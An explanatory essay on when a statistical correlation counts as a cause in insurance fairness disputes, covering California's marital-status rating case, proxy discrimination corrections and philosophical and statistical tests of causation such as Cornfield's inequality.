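# When a statistical correlation counts as a cause in fairness disputes, and why the answer changes across time and place

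## Correlation, cause and the pricing of risk

Insurers, lenders, employers and courts often decide how to treat people using facts that correlate with an outcome, such as a crash, an unpaid loan or a new offence. Usually nobody has shown that these facts cause the outcome. People who lose by these decisions tend to object that a mere correlation is no reason to treat them worse. The decision-makers tend to reply that the correlation is real and that they can explain it. Philosophers, actuaries (who calculate insurance prices), regulators and judges disagree about when such an explanation is good enough. The argument has run longest and most openly in insurance.

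Since 1996 California's regulations have let car insurers charge married and unmarried drivers different prices. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, prices must depend chiefly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. The state's insurance commissioner may allow other rating factors (facts about a customer used to set the price) if they have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers sued in 2022, alleging that insurers charged them some $56 to $100 more than married drivers. They lost by two judges to one in the California Court of Appeal's *Ison v. Lara* (2026). Two months after winning, the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to end the practice. In a statement published in Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026), he said marital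 status was among the circumstances that "have nothing to do with how someone behaves behind the wheel". Insurers still defend the factor, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?*. By mid-November the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) listed no final rule.

Whether marital status predicts losses, whether it causes them, and whether insurers may use it are separate questions, and the parties in California were answering different ones. Ison conceded that marital status predicts losses and argued only about whether insurers may use it. The judges therefore asked whether later civil rights statutes overrode the regulation, and the majority held that they did not. Nobody in the case had to show that marriage makes anyone a safer driver. Lara's remark, however, is essentially a claim about causes, and the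 statement contains no evidence for it.

### Prediction and causation

Two things are correlated, in the broad sense that these disputes require, if knowing one improves the prediction of the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability. A factor is a cause of an outcome if changing it, and letting the rest of the situation respond, would change the outcome or its probability. Bigger shoes would not teach a child to read, but a year of lessons probably would. Age is the confounder, a third factor that affects both foot size and reading ability and so makes them correlate. A mediator is a factor through which a cause has its effect. For example, salt on an icy road prevents accidents through a mediator, the melting of the ice. A proxy predicts an outcome because it stands in for another factor that is unmeasured or may not be used, as a lit window stands in for somebody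 being at home.

Marriage could be related to car crashes in several of these ways. Having a spouse at home may lead people to drive less at night, which would make marriage a cause and night driving the mediator. Or cautious people may be both more likely to marry and less likely to crash. Caution would then be the confounder, and the insurer would be using marital status as a proxy for a trait it cannot observe. The insurer's loss records could look the same in both cases.

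The link between marriage and fewer crashes is fairly well supported in very different populations, not only in California, but its cause is unknown. *Individual characteristics associated with road traffic collisions and healthcare seeking in low- and middle-income countries and territories* (2024) covered 43,054 people aged 25 to 64 in 13 countries. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the odds that a married or cohabiting person had been in a non-fatal collision in the past year were 0.70 times those of a single person (95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.88). The analysis did not account for distance travelled, so the married may simply have spent less time on the road. *The Role of Marital Status in the Association between Benzodiazepines, Psychotropics and Injurious Road Traffic Crashes* (2014), a nationwide Swedish study of older drivers, found substantially lower risks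 among the married than among the widowed or divorced. It suggests differences in health as a possible explanation, but says the factors at work "remain to be determined".

### How an insurer arrives at a price

An insurer cannot know which customers will crash, so it sets prices by group. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) explains that the premium, in its simplest form, is the expected cost of accidents in the customer's group. If one company insured everybody, it could charge them all the same price. Competition makes insurers sort customers into groups with different expected costs, which the trade calls risk classification.

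Suppose a company insures 1,000 drivers, half with a 5 per cent chance of a $10,000 claim in a year and half with a 10 per cent chance. Ignoring expenses and profit, a driver in the safer half costs $500 on average and a driver in the riskier half $1,000, so a single price of $750 covers the expected claims. If a rival finds a fact that distinguishes the two groups and offers the safer drivers a price of $600, they leave. The original company keeps customers who cost $1,000 on average and pay $750, and it must either raise its price or start classifying too. This is an example of adverse selection, in which an insurer charging an average price ends up with a disproportionate share of expensive customers. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Amicus Brief Opposing Use of Marital Status in Auto Insurance* (2025), filed in support of Ison, every US state except New Hampshire requires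 drivers to buy car insurance. Safe drivers there cannot lawfully avoid an average price by going without cover, but they can change company.

The rival in this example can use any fact that separates the halves, whether or not it is a cause. Causes do matter when the reason for classifying is to reduce moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else bears the loss. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023) mention this reason in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*. A price that rises with mileage gives a driver a reason to drive less, but this reduces losses only if driving less reduces crashes. A surcharge on a factor that merely predicts crashes would not reduce losses in this way.

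Barry and Charpentier describe how the wish to beat competitors grew into a more ambitious idea, that of a perfect rate at which each class would contain only people of identical risk. Let *Y* be a customer's cost over the year and Θ a variable that would capture that customer's risk completely. The variance of *Y*, which measures how widely costs scatter around their average, then splits into two parts:

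Var[*Y*] = E[Var[*Y* | Θ]] + Var[E[*Y* | Θ]]

The insurer bears E[Var[*Y* | Θ]], the variance in costs due to chance among people with the same risk, Θ. Policyholders bear Var[E[*Y* | Θ]], the variance in expected costs across risk levels, because their premiums depend on their expected costs. Better data shift some of the variance from the insurer to the policyholders. In practice, as Barry and Charpentier stress, nobody ever knows Θ.

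In the example above, if the two halves are all there is to know about the drivers' risk, the insurer's part is 6,875,000 (in squared dollars) and the policyholders' part is 62,500, less than 1 per cent of the total. Knowing which half a driver belongs to therefore helps very little in predicting whether that driver will crash this year. Yet a company that ignores the difference loses $250 on every customer it has left. A factor can thus be nearly useless for predicting what will happen to one person and still be essential to an insurer's business, which helps explain why the two sides in these disputes so often fail to address each other's arguments.

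Insurers defend classification as fair as well as prudent. Under actuarial fairness, each customer's price should match the expected cost of their group. Fröhlich and Williamson credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with the principle's modern formulation, in 1963. They connect it to Aristotle's maxim that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment, taking "equal" to mean equal in risk, and contrast it with solidarity, under which everyone contributes the same to the common pool. Barry and Charpentier report that the Kansas insurance regulator adopted a similar standard in 1909, counting a price as "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people in the same way.

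It is difficult to say who is similar to whom. Actuarial fairness always depends on sorting people into groups, and somebody has to choose which facts define them. The Consumer Federation of America's test of five insurers in April 2025 shows how much that choice matters. The federation used each company's website to request six-month quotes for a 50-year-old woman with a perfect driving record and a 2016 Honda Civic, changing only her marital status.

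| Insurer | Quote if married | Extra if single or divorced | Extra if widowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEICO | $250.40 | $81.00 | $13.70 |
| Progressive | $414.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| State Farm | $720.65 | none | none |
| Allstate | $792.00 | $28.00 | none |
| Mercury | $940.88 | $108.00 | $108.00 |

GEICO charged this driver 32 per cent more for being single, Progressive charged less than 2 per cent more, and State Farm charged nothing extra. The Consumer Federation of America concluded that insurers do not really need to use marital status. That slightly overstates the case, because State Farm does surcharge unmarried drivers with 11 or fewer years of experience, and companies with different customers and different rating factors can reasonably find that marital status improves their predictions by different amounts. But this defence creates a problem for insurers, because if the surcharge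 depends on which other facts a company uses, no single price is the actuarially fair one for this woman. A price is actuarially fair only relative to a classification, and the principle of actuarial fairness does not determine which classification to use or require that the facts in it be causes.

### What the law rules out

In US insurance law, unfair discrimination is a price difference that is not justified by a difference in expected cost, or that a statute forbids. A statute can therefore forbid a price difference that the insurer's figures fully justify, which was essentially Ison's case.

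The statutes usually name protected characteristics, traits such as race or sex that the law restricts as grounds for decisions. The California Civil Rights Department's *Unruh FAQ* (2024) lists religion, disability, genetic information and marital status among the traits protected by the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's general anti-discrimination statute for businesses. The list has grown over time. The legislature added marital status in 2005, nine years after the commissioner had approved it as a rating factor.

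A rule can also harm a protected group disproportionately without mentioning it. This is called disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in European law. According to census estimates that the Consumer Federation of America submitted to the court, 50.5 per cent of white Californians are married and living with their spouse, compared with 42.0 per cent of Latino and 29.4 per cent of Black Californians. A surcharge on unmarried people therefore affects Latino and Black Californians disproportionately, although it explicitly distinguishes people only by marital status.

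The group also calls marital status "a proxy for race". The census figures are good evidence of disparate impact, although they describe the whole population and not insured drivers. But they do not establish that marital status predicts crashes because it stands in for race. To show that, one would have to compare married and unmarried drivers of the same race and find that the prediction weakens or disappears. A factor can disadvantage one group most even if none of its predictive power comes from membership of that group, and insurers accused of using a proxy usually say this is true of the factor they use.

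### Three objections to a classification

Barry, an actuary, and Charpentier, a mathematician, reviewed a century of disputes over insurance classifications and found that critics had made three different complaints.

One complaint is that the classification is false, the result of a mistake or prejudice. Pricing by star sign would be an example. Barry and Charpentier also cite 1970s underwriting manuals that described women as unreliable and unable to make financial decisions. In principle, better data should settle such complaints.

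In another kind of complaint, critics accept the correlation but deny that it is causal. In American lawsuits of the 1980s over pricing by sex, the plaintiffs accepted that women's car insurance claims cost less than men's. They argued that women drove fewer miles, that mileage caused accidents, and that insurers should price by mileage instead of sex. *Melting contestation* (Barry and Charpentier, 2023), a later version of the same study, also puts the dispute over credit scores in this category.

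The remaining complaint is that a classification may be accurate and causal and still be unacceptable, because it entrenches an injustice or makes people pay for something they could not help. Most countries prohibit health insurers from using genetic data, while accepting that genes affect health.

Marital status has drawn more than one of these complaints. In the remark about behaviour behind the wheel, Lara denied that marital status affects driving. Harvey Rosenfield of Consumer Watchdog, who wrote Proposition 103, said that voters wanted prices to follow "factors within a person's control", an objection that would still apply even if marriage were proven to make people drive better. The typology does not fit this case neatly, because Barry and Charpentier reserve the non-causal heading for variables that people know to be non-causal. Nobody knows whether marriage affects driving, and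 the same is true of many other rating factors.

The paper acknowledges this weakness. It argues that direct causation is very hard to establish, so calling a factor a cause is often more a socially constructed judgement than a scientific proof. Its example is Frederick Hoffman, who published a book in 1896, with the support of the Prudential life insurance company, on the higher mortality of Black Americans. Hoffman inferred an innate racial cause, where others would have looked to living conditions. According to the paper, the difference between a non-causal correlation and an unacceptable cause is whether the explanation "makes (causal) sense in a given time and place". The paper raises the question of when a correlation is accepted as a cause, but says the answer is far beyond its scope.

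The distinction matters in practice because the two complaints call for different remedies. If sex merely stands in for mileage, the insurer can measure mileage and charge for that instead, and people who drive little will pay little whatever their sex. If a gene causes illness, there is no better variable to find, so society must either let insurers charge carriers more or bar insurers from pricing on the gene and spread the cost over everyone insured. An insurer, regulator or judge who calls a factor a cause is therefore partly deciding who will pay for the associated losses.

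## How a factor can predict losses without causing them

An insurer can learn from its claims records which customers cost more, but rarely why. At least six arrangements of causes can produce the same correlation. The easiest way to tell them apart is to draw each as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

### Routes to a correlation

The factor may simply be a cause. People who drive further give themselves more opportunities to crash:

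mileage → claims

A cause may also work through a mediator. Plaintiffs in the American lawsuits of the 1980s explained the gap between men's and women's claims in this way:

sex → mileage → claims

With a common cause, or confounder, the predictor itself need do nothing. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1958 that studies of smokers had shown only a correlation with lung cancer. He suggested that some people's genes both inclined them to smoke and gave them the disease:

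smoking ← genes → lung cancer

Fisher was wrong, because smoking does cause lung cancer. But Barry and Charpentier say that life insurers left smoking status out of their mortality tables before the 1980s because of this controversy. Insurers did not need to wait for it to be resolved to make accurate predictions. If Fisher had been right, smokers would still have died younger and a surcharge on them would have been just as accurate, although they would in effect have been paying for their genes.

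Sometimes the loss, or the condition behind it, causes the predictor. A health insurer may find that people without jobs cost more to cover. Unemployment may well damage health, but illness also costs people their jobs:

illness → unemployment

A lasting illness can lead first to a person's dismissal and later to medical bills. The bills cannot have caused the dismissal, because they came after it. Apparent reverse causation in insurance therefore often turns out to be a common cause when the events are dated.

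Selection into the data can create a correlation between things that have no connection in the general population. Suppose that half of all applicants have a garage and half are skilled drivers, and that the two are unrelated. Skilled drivers claim at 5 per cent a year and the others at 10 per cent. A company accepts anyone who either has a garage or passes a strict driving test:

garage → acceptance ← skill → fewer claims

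Consider an example in which skilled drivers claim at 5 per cent and unskilled drivers at 10 per cent. Every customer without a garage is skilled, but only half of those with a garage are. Customers with garages therefore claim at 7.5 per cent and the rest at 5 per cent, even though having a garage makes nobody a worse driver. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) observe in *What is fair?* that correlations among rating factors are often artefacts of an insurer's mix of customers. The same two factors may thus be strongly related at one company and unrelated at another.

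Finally, there may be nothing behind a correlation but luck:

star sign &nbsp;&nbsp; claims &nbsp;&nbsp; (no arrow)

The more variables an insurer searches, the more likely it is to find one that correlates with losses by chance. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 50 factors are typical in pricing car insurance sold directly to customers. Fifty factors form 1,225 pairs. If none of those pairs had a real connection with claims, about 61 would still pass the conventional test of statistical significance, which lets through one in twenty by chance.

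A company can eliminate most chance correlations by checking them against another year's claims. This check does not eliminate correlations produced by a common cause or by selection, because they last as long as the arrangement that produced them. The company therefore cannot conclude from years of accurate forecasts that a factor causes losses.

### Sex and mileage

The plaintiffs' argument about mileage is easiest to assess with invented figures. Suppose that low-mileage drivers have a 5 per cent chance of a $10,000 claim in a year and high-mileage drivers a 10 per cent chance, whatever their sex. Suppose also that 70 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women are high-mileage drivers. The average chance of a claim is then 8.5 per cent for men (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) and 6.5 per cent for women (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5). A company that prices by sex alone would charge men $850 and women $650, ignoring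 expenses and profit.

| Driver | Expected cost | Price by sex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, low mileage | $500 | $850 | overpays $350 |
| Man, high mileage | $1,000 | $850 | underpays $150 |
| Woman, low mileage | $500 | $650 | overpays $150 |
| Woman, high mileage | $1,000 | $650 | underpays $350 |

As a group, each sex pays enough to cover its own losses, so the prices are actuarially fair relative to this classification. Within each sex, people who drive little subsidise people who drive a lot. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a single price of $750 would be wrong by $250 for everybody, whereas pricing by sex is wrong by $210 on average, so an insurer with no better information has a reason to use sex. But the man who drives little pays more than he would under a single price, and he has the best reason to complain. Barry and Charpentier quote a warning from 1977 that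 underwriters adopt "cheap screening indicators" in place of solid information, and sex is cheaper to record than mileage.

If the company measures mileage and charges $500 or $1,000 accordingly, all four drivers pay their expected cost. Some men and women pay more than they did when prices were based on sex, and others pay less, but men still pay $850 on average and women $650.

If being a man leads people to drive more, the total effect of sex on claims in this example is 2 percentage points, including its effect through mileage. Its direct effect, the difference that remains when mileage is held fixed, is zero. The definition given earlier lets the rest of the situation respond, so under that definition sex is a cause and mileage is the mediator. The plaintiffs had the direct effect in mind. An insurer and a plaintiff could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree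 about whether sex causes claims.

However, the lack of a direct effect is not enough to disqualify a factor, because nearly every cause works through something else. Mileage causes crashes only because people who drive further cross more junctions and meet more cars. The plaintiffs' stronger point is that an insurer who knows a driver's mileage would learn nothing more about the driver's risk from their sex. The example assumes this, and we would need data to check whether it is true of real drivers. If men also claimed more than women at equal mileage, pricing by mileage would capture only part of the difference in their claims.

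European rules treat factors like mileage similarly. Insurers in the European Union may no longer price by sex, but the official guidelines still let them use "true risk factors" that correlate with it. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) concludes that insurers may therefore keep using substitutes for sex even where this results in indirect discrimination. That conclusion seems too broad. Mileage in the example is a true risk factor because it predicts claims among men and among women separately, but some factors predict claims only because they indicate who is a man.

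### Why deleting a factor does not remove it

Let *D* be a barred trait that divides customers into two groups, and let *X* be a neutral factor that equals 0 or 1. One group's members cost 100 a year on average and the other's cost 200, whatever their *X*. The costlier group makes up 20 per cent of the customers with *X* = 0 and 80 per cent of those with *X* = 1.

If an insurer deletes *D* from its data and prices on *X* alone, it will charge customers with *X* = 0 their average cost of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120, and customers with *X* = 1 their average cost of 180. The second set of customers pays 60 more because of a factor that makes no difference to anyone's costs. If the two *X* groups are equal in size, members of the costlier group pay 168 on average and members of the cheaper group pay 132, so more than a third of the original gap of 100 remains. Members of the cheaper group who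 have *X* = 1 are the worst off, because they cost 100 and pay 180.

Actuaries call this proxy discrimination, and it requires no intention on anybody's part. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A fair price to pay*, consider it especially common when companies feed many permitted variables into powerful predictive algorithms. The reason is visible in the formula for the price. When an insurer ignores *D*, its best prediction of the cost *Y* for a customer with *X* = *x* is

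E[*Y* | *x*] = Σ<sub>d</sub> E[*Y* | *x*, *d*] P(*d* | *x*)

Here E[*Y* | *x*, *d*] is the expected cost of a customer with factor *x* in group *d*, and P(*d* | *x*) is that group's share of the customers with factor *x*. The second term amounts to a guess at the customer's group, even though nobody has asked for one. Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022 to replace it with P(*d*), the group's share of all customers:

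price(*x*) = Σ<sub>d</sub> E[*Y* | *x*, *d*] P(*d*)

In the example, half of all customers belong to each group, so the price is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 for everyone. The surcharge on *X* disappears because *X* had no effect of its own. If *X* = 1 instead added 30 to the costs of both groups, pricing on *X* alone would give 120 for *X* = 0 and 210 for *X* = 1, a difference of 90. The formula would give 150 and 180, a difference of only the 30 that *X* adds.

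The formula therefore lets insurers keep using some factors that correlate with a barred trait. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of diabetes, which directly predicts medical costs but is also more common in some ethnic groups. A health insurer could still charge for diabetes, but not for what diabetes suggests about a customer's ethnicity. A customer's native language, by contrast, may predict losses mainly because it correlates with race, and the formula would remove most of its effect on the price.

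Their illustration uses invented data on 589 years of health cover. Women make up 85 per cent of the smokers but 30 per cent of the non-smokers, and women claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. When sex is ignored, smokers have 0.229 claims a year and non-smokers 0.176, a difference of 30 per cent. The formula gives 0.200 and 0.184, a difference of 9 per cent, so most of the apparent effect of smoking was an effect of sex. If the sex with the higher claims smoked less, ignoring sex would instead hide part of the harm from smoking, and the formula would raise the surcharge on smokers.

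Lindholm and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper that a proxy effect requires two conditions. The permitted factor must carry information about the barred trait, and expected costs must still differ by that trait among people who share the permitted factor. Mileage in the earlier example meets only the first condition, because it carries a good deal of information about a driver's sex, but expected costs do not differ by sex at equal mileage. The formula therefore leaves the mileage prices unchanged. Men still pay more on average, but nobody suffers proxy discrimination by this definition, so it offers no remedy to someone who objects to the gap itself.

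### When the corrected price has a causal reading

The formula is also a standard way of adjusting for a confounder. Suppose that *D* influences both *X* and *Y*, that *X* influences *Y*, and that nothing unobserved influences any two of them. Lindholm and colleagues proved in 2022 that under these assumptions

price(*x*) = E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)]

The expression do(*X* = *x*) means intervening to give customers the value *x*, rather than selecting customers who already have it. In the first version of the example, where *X* has no effect on costs, giving everyone *X* = 1 would leave half the customers in each group, so the average cost, and therefore the price, would be 150. The causal effect of *X* is the difference between two prices calculated this way.

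Insurers can rarely be confident of those assumptions. Drivers' health and state of mind, which no company observes, may influence both the factors on an insurer's form and the number of crashes. An insurer could, for example, apply the formula with race as *D* so that marital status no longer acts as a proxy for race. But if cautious people are more likely to marry, married people would still get a lower price for caution that marriage did not give them, so the corrected price would not measure an effect of marriage.

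Lindholm and colleagues accept this. They define proxy discrimination by statistical association and maintain that the formula removes it whether or not the causal assumptions hold. Regulators can therefore require insurers to stop inferring a barred trait without first settling what causes accidents. But a factor can pass the test and still be only correlated with losses. *Insurance Pricing*, written for actuaries by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues in 2023, warned that a rule allowing only direct causes would probably leave insurers with fewer factors and less accurate prices.

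### What the correction costs

The formula also makes prices less accurate. In the example with costs of 100 and 200, the prices of 120 and 180 miss a customer's expected cost by 32 on average, while the uniform price of 150 misses by 50. In the 2024 paper's more realistic simulation of health insurance, women aged 20 to 40 have extra costs, men cost less at every age, and the women are on average ten years younger than the men. The mean squared error was 100 for prices that used both age and sex, 197 for prices that used age alone, and 218 for the corrected prices. Most of the lost accuracy came from barring sex, and the correction then raised the error by about a tenth.

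The corrected prices may also fail to cover the claims. In the smoking illustration, they cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. An insurer can make up the shortfall by raising all prices by the same amount or percentage, or by changing the weights in the formula, here by counting women as 48.3 per cent of customers instead of their actual 44.8 per cent. Competition is a harder problem. A company that charged everybody 150 in the earlier example would face adverse selection, because a rival pricing on *X* alone could offer 120 to customers with *X* = 0. The correction is therefore much easier to sustain if every insurer has to make it.

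The insurer must also know *D*, because it cannot estimate what each group costs at a given *x* without data on who belongs to which group. A company that wants to keep ethnicity out of its prices therefore has to collect data on ethnicity, or obtain it for a representative sample. Many customers may reasonably distrust an insurer that asks. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) offers a partial answer, dealing with how to calculate such prices when the insurer has only a version of the protected trait altered to preserve privacy.

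### Proxy effects in real portfolios

Few insurers hold the data needed to measure proxy effects, and until recently there was little evidence on how large these effects are in practice. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, obtained records from a multinational company that asks for customers' ethnicity but does not use it to set prices. The records cover 165,511 policy-years of car insurance from around 2000, with 41,608 claims. The researchers replaced the names of the five ethnic groups with numbers. Group 1 had 36 claims per 100 policy-years, and the other groups had between 23 and 26.

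Their measure of proxy discrimination is the distance between the actual prices and the nearest set of prices that avoids proxying, divided by the overall variation in price. It runs from 0 to 1. In the example where *X* has no effect of its own, it would equal 1, because all the variation in price comes from proxying. In the real portfolio, it was only 0.00277 for prices that ignored ethnicity. But the effect was strongest in group 1, with a sharp peak among drivers aged about 20. Much of it came through a single rating factor, which the researchers disguised for commercial reasons. One value of that factor applied to 17 per cent of group 1 and to less than 2 per cent of every other group. A portfolio-wide average can evidently hide a substantial effect on a small number of people.

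The study also shows that the correction may do little to reduce price differences between groups. Ethnicity accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in prices calculated without it, and 5.3 per cent after the correction. Most of the difference between the groups' prices therefore came from their different mix of permitted factors, not from guesses about ethnicity.

In *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) split the change in price that follows a small change in a factor into a direct part and a proxy part. With two groups, the proxy part is the change in the probability of belonging to one group, multiplied by the difference in expected cost between the groups. In the example with costs of 100 and 200, moving from *X* = 0 to *X* = 1 raises that probability by 0.6 and the cost difference is 100, so the proxy part is 60, which is the entire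 surcharge. In two real insurance datasets, the proxy effects related to gender were weak but systematic. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) defines an individual customer's "proxy vulnerability" as the price that ignores the trait minus the price that controls for it. In the example, this is 30 for a customer with *X* = 1.

Outsiders who can see only an insurer's quotes can test whether a factor is standing in for race. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analysed 2017 quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher, across 923 zip codes. For each company, they estimated how steeply the premium rose with average insurance losses in the area, then repeated the estimate with an added indicator for areas where most residents were not white. If the slope changes,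 area losses had been standing in partly for race. The slope changed by more than 10 per cent, the threshold they had set, at 16 of the 34 companies, and by as much as 22 per cent at one.

The usual method would have flagged none of them. It treats the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same set of prices, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Accounting for this shared error reduced the margin of error by 92 per cent on average and made the change statistically significant at every company.

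These results are weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than one might infer from the number of companies flagged. The quotes describe neighbourhoods, not individual customers, and the area loss figures date from 2012 to 2014 and do not reflect any one insurer's experience. Legitimate factors that the researchers could not observe may explain part of the pattern. The test also uses premiums, not claims, as its outcome. It can show that prices follow an area's racial composition more closely than the measured losses justify, but only claims data could show whether race was helping to predict the losses.

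## Tests for calling a correlation causal

An insurer that has removed every proxy effect it can measure still has only a correlation. Philosophers disagree about what more it would need before calling the correlated factor a cause. Their four main accounts of causation require different evidence, and a factor such as marital status can count as a cause under one account but not under another.

### Four accounts of causation

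David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that all we observe of causation is that events of one kind are always followed by events of another. No rating factor meets that standard. Most smokers never develop lung cancer, and *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) lists this fact among the arguments critics once used against the theory that smoking causes the disease. Relaxing "always" to "more often" admits false causes, such as a falling barometer, which regularly precedes a storm without causing it.

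The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that even genuine regularities depend on a stable arrangement of causes and can disappear when that arrangement changes. For example, among people who use similar roads, those who drive further probably crash more. If the long-distance drivers switch to motorways, where each mile is much safer, the pattern may weaken or reverse. An insurer that finds a regularity in one country's claims therefore needs a reason to expect it in another country's.

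Probabilistic accounts of causation are less strict than Hume's. They require a cause to raise the probability of its effect when we hold the effect's other causes fixed. Cartwright illustrated the need to control for other causes in 1979 with the life insurer TIAA, which had told her that its policyholders lived longer than other companies' customers. Buying a TIAA policy does not lengthen anyone's life. The company served people who worked in education, and they tended to live longer whoever insured them.

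Ding and VanderWeele (2014) point out in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* that holding other causes fixed can even reverse a correlation. Suppose that 8.8 per cent of drivers who have taken a safety course make an insurance claim in a year, compared with 6.4 per cent of those who have not, so the course appears to do harm. But 80 per cent of the trained drivers live in cities, compared with 20 per cent of the untrained. Trained drivers claim less often than untrained ones both in cities (10 per cent against 12 per cent) and in the country (4 per cent against 5 per cent).

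This test works only for someone who already knows a good deal about causes. The insurer must know that living in a city affects claims, and must have recorded where people live. It must also avoid holding a mediator fixed, because comparing men and women at equal mileage would hide any effect sex has through mileage.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, provided that the intervention affects *Y* only through *X*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses the same idea with the notation do(*X* = *x*). To apply it to marital status, we would have to ask how often single drivers would crash if something unrelated to their character led them to marry. Cautious people would then be no more likely to marry than anyone else, so caution could not explain any remaining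 difference in crash rates.

It can be unclear which intervention a causal claim refers to. A hasty wedding to obtain a visa might affect someone's driving differently from a marriage after a long courtship. Some epidemiologists consider a causal question well defined only if it specifies an intervention that people could carry out in practice. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, consider this far too restrictive. In Pearl's example, the moon causes tides although nobody can move it. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. Woodward and Pearl allow interventions that are possible only in principle, which matters for the dispute over whether race or sex can be a cause.

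Other philosophers want a mechanism, meaning the steps by which the factor produces the outcome. This would rule out star signs, but people are good at inventing mechanisms. Marriage might make drivers safer by keeping them at home at night, or more dangerous by giving them children who distract them in the car. Both stories are plausible, and we can't tell the net effect from either. People can also know that something is a cause without knowing the mechanism, as sailors knew that citrus fruit prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. US regulators ask insurers for a "rational explanation", which is a weaker version of the demand for a mechanism.

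### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial carries out the intervention, assigning the treatment at random. Zhang and Small (2026) explain in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that this balances the groups on every other cause of the outcome, including unmeasured ones. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the trial grows.

Zhang and Small describe what can happen without a randomised trial. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who had received vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who had not. The treated patients survived about 160 days longer on average. Randomised trials later found no effect. Doctors had apparently classified the vitamin C patients as terminal much earlier in their illness.

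Insurers can rarely run such trials on rating factors, because they cannot assign customers to marry, grow older or take up smoking. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) distinguishes trials, which create data, from predictive models, which analyse existing data. More computing power therefore does not make a model a substitute for a trial. The academy considers causation very difficult and perhaps impossible to demonstrate even for driving experience, which hardly anyone disputes as a rating factor.

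Occasionally, events outside researchers' control determine who falls into each group being compared. Zhang and Small discuss a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. The researchers excluded crashes for which the driver was responsible, since such drivers might have been more prone to depression anyway. Of the bereaved, 31 per cent had been unable to shake off low spirits on at least three of the previous seven days, compared with 10 per cent of matched married people. An insurer that compared the crash records of bereaved and married drivers in the same way would learn something about the effect of losing a spouse, but much less about the effect of never having had one.

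### Fisher's objections to the smoking theory

Nobody has run a trial that assigned people to smoke, so scientists had to use other evidence to judge whether smoking causes lung cancer, and by 1958 they had a lot of it. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* gives figures from a large study of American men in which lung cancer killed 104 of every 100,000 smokers each year, compared with 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers. The ratio is 10.7 when calculated from the unrounded rates.

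Ronald Fisher, who pioneered randomised experiments, did not dispute the correlation between smoking and cancer, but he offered two other explanations for it in the letters and articles collected in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959). Irritation from an early, undetected cancer might make people want to smoke, or genes might influence both smoking and cancer.

Fisher had some evidence for the genetic explanation. Among German male twins, 12 of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. When a critic replied that identical twins might copy each other, Fisher produced data on British twins, most of them female. Of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, 23 had similar smoking habits, as did 21 of 26 pairs who grew up together. This is fairly good evidence that genes influence smoking, but not that the same genes cause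 lung cancer, which Fisher's explanation also required.

Fisher's other argument concerned inhaling. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had asked hospital patients in Britain whether they inhaled. By Fisher's counts, about 62 per cent of the male smokers with lung cancer did, compared with 68 per cent of the male smokers with other conditions. If a correlation were enough to establish a cause, Fisher wrote, inhaling would cut lung cancer by more than 10 per cent, and the researchers ought to have told the public. He did not believe that inhaling protected anyone, but he argued that Doll and Hill could not accept the correlation between smoking and lung cancer as causal and ignore this one.

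### Cornfield's inequality

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959. They conceded that the kind of gene Fisher described might exist and asked how strong its links with smoking would have to be.

Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for carriers and *b* the lower risk for everyone else, and suppose that smoking itself has no effect. Then

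smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk = [*b* + *p*₁(*a* − *b*)] / [*b* + *p*₀(*a* − *b*)]

If only carriers get the disease, *b* is zero and the risk ratio equals *p*₁/*p*₀. If non-carriers get it too, *b* adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the ratio, which brings it closer to 1. The risk ratio can therefore never exceed *p*₁/*p*₀. A gene that explained a ninefold risk would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

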